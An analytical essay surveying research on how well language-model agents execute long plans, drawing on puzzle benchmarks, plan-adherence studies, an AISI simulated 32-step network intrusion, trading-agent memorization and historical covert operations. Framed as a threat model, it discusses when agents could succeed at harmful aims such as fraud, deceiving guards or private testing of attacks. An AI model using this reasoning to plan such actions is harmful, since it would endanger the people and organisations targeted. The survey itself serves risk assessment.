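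Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but their accuracy began to collapse at about seven or eight disks. When the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, accuracy collapsed at about the same point. The same thing happened with a checker-swapping puzzle, for which the models were less likely to have memorized a method.

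In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the test for the models' failures. Models sometimes cut their answers short, and one wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. Lawsen also pointed out that some versions of the study's river-crossing puzzle had no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped them from their analysis.

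Lawsen acknowledges a weakness in the objection about length. Most models failed before nine disks, though Lawsen estimates that the output limit left room for 12 or 13. Lawsen attributes this to models stopping early when the limit did not force them to. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 moves with ten. Saving space would not explain wrong moves that early.

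Lawsen's programs show that the models knew the method, which would explain why being told it made no difference. Sinha and colleagues similarly conclude, from the dozens of correct moves before the first mistake, that the models had the right plan but failed to execute it. A model that slips once every 40 moves on average has about a 0.2% chance of making 255 correct moves in a row. A text that explains the plan again doesn't help such an agent, but running its own program would solve the problem, and most agents can do that.

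Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. They made separate calls for each move. Every call included the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often meant the model's reasoning had gone wrong. All 1,048,575 moves were correct.

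The effect of voting is easy to calculate if the errors are independent and only one wrong answer competes with the right one. If a single answer is wrong with probability e, and the winner must lead by k votes, the winner is right with probability

1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))^k)

If e is one in a thousand and k is 3, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion. The chance of any mistake over a million moves is then about 0.1%, whereas without voting the model would make about a thousand mistakes. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. Starting each call afresh also kept old reasoning from piling up and confusing the model.

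Most plans don't meet the conditions for this. Somebody has to divide the plan into small steps in advance, and a few lines have to be enough to describe everything that matters about the current position. The model also has to be more likely to give the right answer than any one wrong answer. If its account of how a guard thinks is wrong, most of its votes may repeat the mistake.

### Plans that agents declare and don't follow

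In these puzzles the agent at least tries to follow the plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, found that agents often write a plan and then do something else. They tested three fairly small models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families on four sets of tasks. Two involved using websites, one fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified), and one finding and handling objects in a simulated household (ALFWorld).

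Each agent first wrote a plan for the task. With the plan in its prompt, the agent then worked in the usual loop of acting and reading the result. A program checked whether it had carried out all the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Agents kept to their plans in 12% to 45% of runs on the household tasks, the software tasks and one of the website sets, and in 42% to 68% of runs on the other website set. The paper's summary gives the first range as 22% to 45%, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on software.

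Agents kept to longer plans much less often. In the household tasks, Gemma followed 50% of its plans with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. If the error rate per step were constant, an agent that followed half of its plans with four or five steps should follow over a third of those with six or seven.

The program is a rough measure of whether an agent followed its plan. On a sample of 100 runs, it agreed only modestly with two human judges, and the judges agreed with each other about as little. An agent that departs from its plan also isn't always making a mistake, since it may skip a step that turns out to be unnecessary.

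Having a plan didn't help much. A plan in the prompt raised DeepSeek's success rate on the household tasks from 44% to 48%, while on software a plan lowered it from 38% to 36%. Success rose much more when an ordinary program controlled the order of work and gave the model one part of the plan at a time. With the best such setup, DeepSeek reached 92% on the household tasks and 44% on software. The 92% comes from a method that tries several plans and picks the best attempt, so some of the gain comes from the extra attempts. Breaking the task into subgoals, without choosing among several complete attempts, raised household success to 84%.

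Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the plans' quality. In the household tasks, the ratings were almost unrelated to success. DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 out of 3 in the arrangement that succeeded 48% of the time, and 2.53 in the one that succeeded 92%. This supports the worry that a good rating for a military plan may be a poor predictor of what would happen if the plan were carried out.

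Other researchers have built software that keeps a model to a written plan. Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026), in *RunAgent*, observe that a model told to do something for every item in a set usually does it for only some of them. Their system turns such an instruction into a separate step for each item, checks every result and retries the failures. Garg, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PADME*, convert written procedures into a chart of steps and decisions, which a person can correct before the agent uses it. The agent then chooses only among the branches on the chart. Both teams report better results than with earlier methods. Much of models' apparent inability to follow a plan may therefore come from how developers connected them to it.

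### Manuals with thousands of pages

Some procedures are too long for a chart. In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on two jobs that people do by following large rulebooks. The first was to read a hospital's summary of a patient's stay and assign the correct diagnosis codes. The coding manual includes 120 pages of guidelines, a 1,304-page index and a 1,942-page list of codes. The second was to calculate the offence level that US federal sentencing guidelines assign to a crime.

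GPT-5 could search the manuals in several ways, including with browsing tools and with a team of specialized agents. At best, it got the complete set of codes right in 1% of 1,000 medical cases and the exact offence level in 15.5% of 200 legal cases. The average medical case has about 13 codes, so someone who got each code right 90% of the time and added no wrong ones would get only about a quarter of such cases entirely right. But GPT-5 never found more than 37% of the correct codes. In the legal cases, its answers were off by between two and three levels on average, which can change the recommended sentence by many months.

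Soni and colleagues examined 50 failed runs to find where each first went wrong. In 38, the model made an inconsistent choice, often by entering the wrong part of the manual early and then continuing coherently from there. In seven it stopped before finishing, and in five it missed a required adjustment. The 38 resemble drift, except that the model got no signal that it had gone wrong. A wrong diagnosis code looks much like a right one and doesn't trigger the error message that an agent usually sees after typing a wrong command.

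The test has no human baseline, and a perfect score may be impossible because medical coders disagree with one another. The reference offence levels come from memoranda that lawyers wrote for the court, although people checked them against the case documents. Finding the rules that apply to a patient also involves some planning, so these results don't measure execution alone. They do show that an agent can have the right text and still end up far from the right result. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

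### A network attack in 32 steps

Some agents have now completed long sequences in a more realistic setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An agent must complete 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, to steal data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps include exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs function. In April 2026, the Institute reported that a model had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

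Taking the 32nd root of these success rates gives the effective reliability per step, after any recovery, which is about 96% for the April result and 98% for the May one. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. A true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce 3 successes in 10, which corresponds to 92% to 99% per step. The improvement between April and May could also be due to chance.

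The rates don't measure how often the agents made mistakes. If an agent went wrong at one step in five, it would need to recover about 81% of the time to match the April result and about 92% of the time to match the May one. The agents probably recovered often, because each step can take many commands. The evaluation in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, or about three million per step, and an agent that got everything right the first time wouldn't need most of them. At least for tasks on a computer, this counts against the impression, mentioned earlier, that language-model agents are particularly weak at recovering when plans go wrong.

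The agents also had to find the route through the network, so the failures include bad plans as well as bad execution. At the May rate, a chain three times as long would succeed about 22% of the time. The score counts only the milestones an agent reaches, so a clumsy failed attempt uses tokens but doesn't lower the score. On a real company's network, the same attempt might alert somebody, which would make the mistake harder to recover from.

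## When conditions or opponents depart from the text

A chess book can teach a player a good opening, but the opponent may make a move the book doesn't cover. Most of the agents described so far didn't face this problem because they were using software or solving puzzles, with no opponent. One of the older experiments on learning from text did include an opponent, and it combined reading with simulation.

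### A manual and 500 rehearsals per move

*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes a program that plays *Civilization II*, a game in which each player founds cities, develops technology and raises armies. The program controls about 18 units at a time, each with about 15 possible actions, so each move has roughly 10²¹ possible combinations.

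The program was a small neural network, not a language model, and it started every game untrained. Before each move, it simulated 500 continuations of 20 steps each in a copy of the game and compared the two sides' scores at the end. It used those scores to adjust its estimates of which actions were good. The version with the official manual also picked the manual sentence, out of 2,083, that it rated most relevant to the current position. It used the same scores to learn how words such as "river" related to places on the map.

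| Player | Games won within 100 steps | Full-length games won |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program, no text | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| Neural network, no text | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Neural network, scrambled manual | 40.3% | Not reported |
| Neural network, real manual | 53.7% | 65.4% |

The researchers scrambled the manual by moving its words to random positions, which destroyed the sentences. The player that received this version still won far more often than the best player without text. So about half of the manual's apparent benefit, 14.2 of 27.6 points, can't have come from what its sentences say. Some of it probably came from the larger network that a player needs to process any text, and the game vocabulary left in the scrambled manual may also have provided some information. The remaining 13.4 points are the better estimate of what the advice contributed.

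The manual was most useful early in the game. The researchers mixed it with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* to check whether the program could find relevant sentences. The program picked a sentence from the manual 94.2% of the time during the first 25 steps, but only 71.8% over the whole game, compared with 50% for guessing. Branavan and colleagues point out that the manual is for beginners and covers little of later play. When they took it away after step 50, the program won 53.3% of its games, about as many as when it kept the manual throughout.

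This fits the moderate version of the argument about ready-made plans. The manual helped the program find good moves sooner, and the program used simulation to test them and to choose moves when the manual had no more advice to give. But the table includes no player that used the manual without simulation, so the experiment can't show how well a player would have done with the manual alone.

The program also had an unusually good simulator, because it could save the real game, try something and reload. Over 100 steps, this let it rehearse 50,000 times under the game's actual rules. Its opponent was the game's built-in player, which followed fixed rules and didn't learn. All the programs settled on attacking early, which is the fastest way to beat that opponent.

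### Guatemala and the Bay of Pigs

In June 1954 the CIA helped overthrow Jacobo Árbenz, the elected president of Guatemala, whose land reform had taken unused land from large owners, including an American fruit company. A small force of exiles crossed the border from Honduras and did badly in most of the fighting. But a radio station that pretended to broadcast from inside Guatemala described a large rebel army, and a few aircraft attacked towns. Guatemalan officers came to fear that the United States would invade if the rebels lost. They refused to fight for Árbenz, and he resigned nine days after the invasion began.

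According to an essay published by the History News Network, the Eisenhower administration let the CIA plan a covert programme against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba because the agency seemed invincible after its successes in Iran and Guatemala. Several officers who had worked on Guatemala joined the programme. It began in 1960 with propaganda and support for guerrillas, and grew into a landing by sea at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961.

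| | Guatemala, 1954 | Cuba, 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Invaders | About 480 men, by land | About 1,400 exiles, by sea |
| Radio | A station pretending to be inside the country | Radio Swan, on an island off Honduras |
| Aircraft | A few planes that frightened towns and officers | Bombers painted to look like Cuba's own |
| The government's army | The old officer corps, which could turn on the president | A new army, led by men who had fought for Castro |
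| Armed civilians | Few, because the army refused to arm them | A militia of perhaps 200,000 |
| Result | The president resigned | Cuba defeated the landing within three days |

The first three rows show what the planners reused, and the next two show why it was unlikely to work again. In Guatemala the invaders only had to scare the army's officers into abandoning the president, not defeat the army. In Cuba, Castro had dissolved the army he inherited by 1961, so the officers most likely to abandon him were gone.

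The Cuban side had also studied Guatemala. Ernesto "Che" Guevara, who became one of Castro's closest colleagues, was living in Guatemala City when Árbenz fell. He concluded that Árbenz should have armed the population and fought, and that a revolution couldn't trust the old army. Cuba's new government replaced that army and built up a militia. It's hard to say how much Guatemala influenced this, because Castro had just beaten the old army in a war and had plenty of other reasons to get rid of it. Still, the Americans took their method for bringing down a government from the same case Guevara had used to identify weaknesses to remove.

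Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, investigated the failure that year. According to the National Security Archive (2026), he found that the operation depended on an assumption by Richard Bissell, the official in charge, that the invasion would work "like a deus ex machina", the god who resolves the plot at the end of a play. Kirkpatrick also found that the agency had no good evidence that large numbers of Cubans would join the invaders. His *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961* (Kirkpatrick, 1961) drew on interviews with about 125 employees, but he did not judge officials outside the agency.

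That omission matters because Bissell and others blamed the White House. President Kennedy had cancelled a second air strike meant to destroy the rest of Castro's air force, and the surviving planes then wrecked two of the invaders' supply ships. Warner's *Lessons Unlearned* (1998) describes the brigade's commander pleading all day for supplies and air cover before he sent his last signal. More air cover might have kept the force on the beach longer. It's much less clear how 1,400 men would then have overthrown a government with a loyal army, unless the Guatemalan part of the plan had worked too.

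People often choose precedents by surface similarity, which was strong here. Both cases involved a left-wing government near the United States, exiles willing to fight, and many of the same CIA officers. But the earlier plan had worked because of the state of mind of a few dozen army officers, which is harder to see and to copy.

### Why published plans lose value

A trick that depends on a guard's ignorance works less well after a million people have read about it, because the guard may be one of them, whereas a soup recipe works just as well. Investment strategies can also become less profitable without anyone guarding against them, since each new investor who copies a strategy uses up some of its profit. Economists can measure this decline because they have decades of prices from before and after a strategy was published.

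McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 company characteristics that earlier studies had found to predict stock returns. One is momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently risen to keep rising. For most characteristics, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst. They did this for three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

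The average strategy returned 0.58% a month in the original data, 0.40% between the end of that data and publication, and 0.26% after publication. Using a regression that allows for differences between strategies, the researchers estimated that returns were 26% below the original level before publication and 58% below it afterwards.

The gap before publication helps to separate the effect of luck from the effect of publication. Researchers who search through enough data will find some patterns that are only luck, and those should fade in new data whether or not anyone publishes them. The 26% decline during that gap is an upper limit on the effect of luck, because some investors probably heard about the findings early, from drafts or at conferences. The further decline, 32% of the original return, is the researchers' lowest estimate of the effect of publication.

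Other evidence suggests that investors were reading the studies. After publication, people traded the relevant stocks more and bet more against the stocks that followers of a strategy would avoid. The strategies' returns held up better in stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, where copying a strategy costs more. Similarly, old reports of software flaws stay useful for attacking organisations that haven't installed the fix.

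The average strategy kept some of its value after publication, so a published plan can still be worth borrowing. But the text's author usually reports what the plan achieved before anyone else knew about it. An agent that used that figure as its forecast would have expected more than twice the return these strategies later earned.

### Traders that may remember the answer

Researchers usually test a trading agent by replaying past prices and news and calculating what it would have earned. This is risky with a language model because the replayed period may fall before its training cutoff (the date its training text ends), so the model may have already read what happened. Comparing the same agent's results on periods before and after the cutoff helps distinguish remembering outcomes from predicting them.

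Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023. They compared the agents' returns in the middle half of 2021 and the second half of 2024, because the market rose by about 13% or 14% in both periods. Returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. When the researchers altered important inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the prices with random ones, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. An agent that reasoned from its inputs should have changed its predictions more often.

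The researchers conclude that such agents are repeating history instead of trading. That may be too strong, since two periods with the same overall rise can differ in other ways, and a return that falls by half is still positive. But what the agents still earned doesn't prove skill either, because anyone who held stocks in that rising market made money.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested agents built on six models in 91 runs across 2020, 2022 and 2026, hiding each headline until the minute it was published. He then subtracted the part of each return that came from holding the market or a familiar style of stock. The remainder, which investors call alpha, wasn't statistically significant in any run.

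He also asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. For dates after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

In a second study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) had agents decide whether to bet on a stock shortly before the company announced its earnings, when foresight should be most valuable. The study covered 598 announcements. Given only the stock's symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the stock's direction 59.2% of the time before its training cutoff and 53.3% after it. An agent built on Google's Gemini gained 0.33% per announcement before its cutoff when it could see the company's name, and lost 0.26% after it. None of the agents did better than simply buying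 before every announcement.

Hiding names and dates doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models often reproduced old economic figures almost exactly, even when the researchers masked the details or told the models to ignore later knowledge. In *MemTrial* (2026), hiding the dates didn't remove the models' advantage in the months before their cutoffs. The models may have recognised the period anyway, or those months may have happened to suit the portfolios they chose.

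Another approach is to use models that were not trained on later text. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) reports that the alpha of standard models fell by more than 15 percentage points from a period covered by their training to a later one, while the alpha of commercial models designed to exclude later knowledge stayed about the same.

These tests show that an agent can easily seem to foresee an outcome it only remembers, so success on an old case is weak evidence that it can plan a new one. They're less useful for judging foresight in general, because stock prices already reflect what many well-informed people expect, and most professional investors struggle to beat the market too. A guard at a gate is a much less demanding opponent than the market. The models in Wang's benchmark were also small or mid-sized, not the strongest available.

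The agents did follow instructions well. Telling an agent to keep 30% of its money in cash when markets looked uncertain cut the share it held in stocks by an average of 30 percentage points, and the share fell in all six comparisons. An agent can therefore carry out someone else's strategy reliably without being able to tell whether it still works.

### Trying things instead of foreseeing them

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. If so, an agent can try a borrowed plan on a small scale and replan from the resulting situation. Much of what looks like foresight in people is probably this kind of trial and replanning.

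How well trying things can replace foresight depends mainly on what a failure costs. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, there is a probability q that the failure is final, because it alerts the target or uses up something the agent can't replace. An agent that keeps trying until it either succeeds or suffers a final failure has this overall chance of success:

success = p / (p + q(1 − p))

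| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.1% of failures are final | 1% are final | 10% are final | Every failure is final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

An agent with a very poor plan does well if its failures do little harm. Raising p from 1% to 10% through better foresight hardly matters in the first column, but makes success ten times as likely in the last. The formula assumes that the agent can make unlimited attempts and learns nothing from them. If it learned, a poor initial plan would matter even less.

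Mass fraud belongs near the left of the table. A swindler who writes to thousands of strangers doesn't need to foresee how any one of them will react, because those who ignore the message seldom warn the rest. Attacking software that an agent can copy and test in private also belongs there, since nobody sees the failed attempts. Deceiving a single organisation belongs further right, and a coup belongs at the right-hand end.

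The air raids before the Bay of Pigs show how a partial attempt can make the next one harder. On 15 April 1961, two days before the landing, the exiles' bombers attacked Cuba's airfields and destroyed some of its planes. Castro now knew that an invasion was close, and his government arrested tens of thousands of suspected opponents, including many who might have helped the invaders. He probably learned more from the raids than the planners did, though they learned from reconnaissance photographs that some Cuban planes had survived.

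Replanning also requires a workable alternative. The CIA had first chosen a landing site near the town of Trinidad, close to mountains where a defeated force might have carried on as guerrillas. Kennedy wanted a quieter landing, so the planners moved it to the Bay of Pigs, which was surrounded by swamp and about 80 miles from those mountains. Once the landing failed, the men on the beach could see that the plan needed changing, but they had hardly any alternatives. The worst-case difficulty of repairing a plan was irrelevant to them, because no amount of thought would have produced a way out.

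Even when failures do little harm, the results may come too late or be too noisy to learn from. The time needed to detect a steady profit among random ups and downs is inversely proportional to the square of the profit's size. If publication makes a strategy 58% less profitable, detecting what is left takes about 5.7 times as long, so a pattern that stood out after ten years of data would need almost 57. Wang found that two runs of the same trading agent, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a trader who judged a plan by one such run would be relying mostly on luck.

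An agent that gets only one attempt can still check parts of the plan beforehand. It can test its tools on a copy, look up the guards' schedule, or ask another model to play the guard. But the role-play is again a simulation, and it will mislead the agent if the simulated guard is more trusting than the real one.

### The theorem that general agents contain world models

An agent that succeeds across many long tasks, including ones it hasn't practiced, can probably predict what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They describe the world by the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, which is much like LeCun's function f except that the result can be uncertain. They define a world model as any set of estimates of these probabilities with limited error.

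The agent receives goals made up of subgoals to reach in order, with up to n subgoals in a sequence. A goal can also offer a choice, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". The agent doesn't have to be perfect. On each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can watch which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then work out an estimate P̂ of every probability, with an error of at most

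|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event that happens half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the estimate is within 24 percentage points if n is 11, within 7.5 if n is 101, and within 2.4 if n is 1,001. Longer goals require a more accurate model. Even an agent with a failure rate of 50% gives an estimate within 10 points if n is 101.

The proof offers the agent bets. For example, an agent might send parcels to a guard, who accepts some and refuses others. Its goal is either to knock first and then have the guard accept at most k of the next 100 parcels, or to ring first and then have him accept more than k. Whether the agent knocks or rings shows which result is more likely. If we repeat the offer with different values of k and the agent switches from ringing to knocking at around 70, the guard must accept about 70% of parcels. The agent's choices reveal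 this probability even though the agent never stated it. The proof needs only a small set of such goals.

The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that its probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes the last two assumptions, but the proof for agents that choose partly at random requires a failure rate below 50%.

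The other assumptions leave out much of what makes opponents difficult. A real guard would grow suspicious after a few odd parcels, so the probabilities of his responses would change. Treating his level of suspicion as part of the state makes the probabilities fixed again. But if he never forgets, the agent can't return to the state in which he trusted it, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't apply to a plan that ends with a city in ruins, unless the agent can restore the city.

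Richens and colleagues also show that the result doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can choose the next action perfectly while its choices contain no information about the probabilities. For the agents it does cover, the theorem proves that their choices contain this information, but not that they use it to plan.

When an agent succeeds by adapting texts, what we can infer about whether it simulates its environment depends on the range of goals it achieves. Reaching one goal with one adapted plan doesn't show that the agent simulates anything, because the plan may simply have suited the situation. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that even ideal behaviour for a single objective doesn't contain full information about the environment. The strong claim that texts replace simulation could therefore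 be true of an agent with a narrow job.

The claim that an agent has only a collection of accounts of how things once turned out is much harder to defend if the agent handles a wide range of long goals. Within the theorem's assumptions, such an agent has a world model, whether it learned from trial and error or from a library of old plans. The model may have come from the texts, and if the agent consults files as it works, part of the model may be in those files.

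Sceptics can also use the theorem in reverse. If LeCun is right that language models lack an adequate world model, then agents built on them can't be good at a wide range of long tasks, and any impressive results must come from a narrower range of tasks than it appears. The inference is fair but offers limited reassurance, because someone who wants to do harm may need only one plan to work.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, describe agents that are good at some goals and bad at others, which is surely the more realistic case. They prove that an agent that does well on goals testing a particular step must have an accurate estimate for that step, even if it is wrong about much else. They also note that success on a long task often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in. An agent that has adapted many accounts of break-ins may know very well what a password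 prompt will do but have little idea what the night staff will do, and its knowledge of passwords won't help if its plan depends on the staff.

Richens and colleagues add that an agent in an environment too complicated to model in advance has to learn as it goes, and it can't learn faster than the environment responds. A computer may respond in milliseconds, which lets an agent make up for a poor model by trying things, but a foreign government may take weeks and will be learning about the agent in the meantime.
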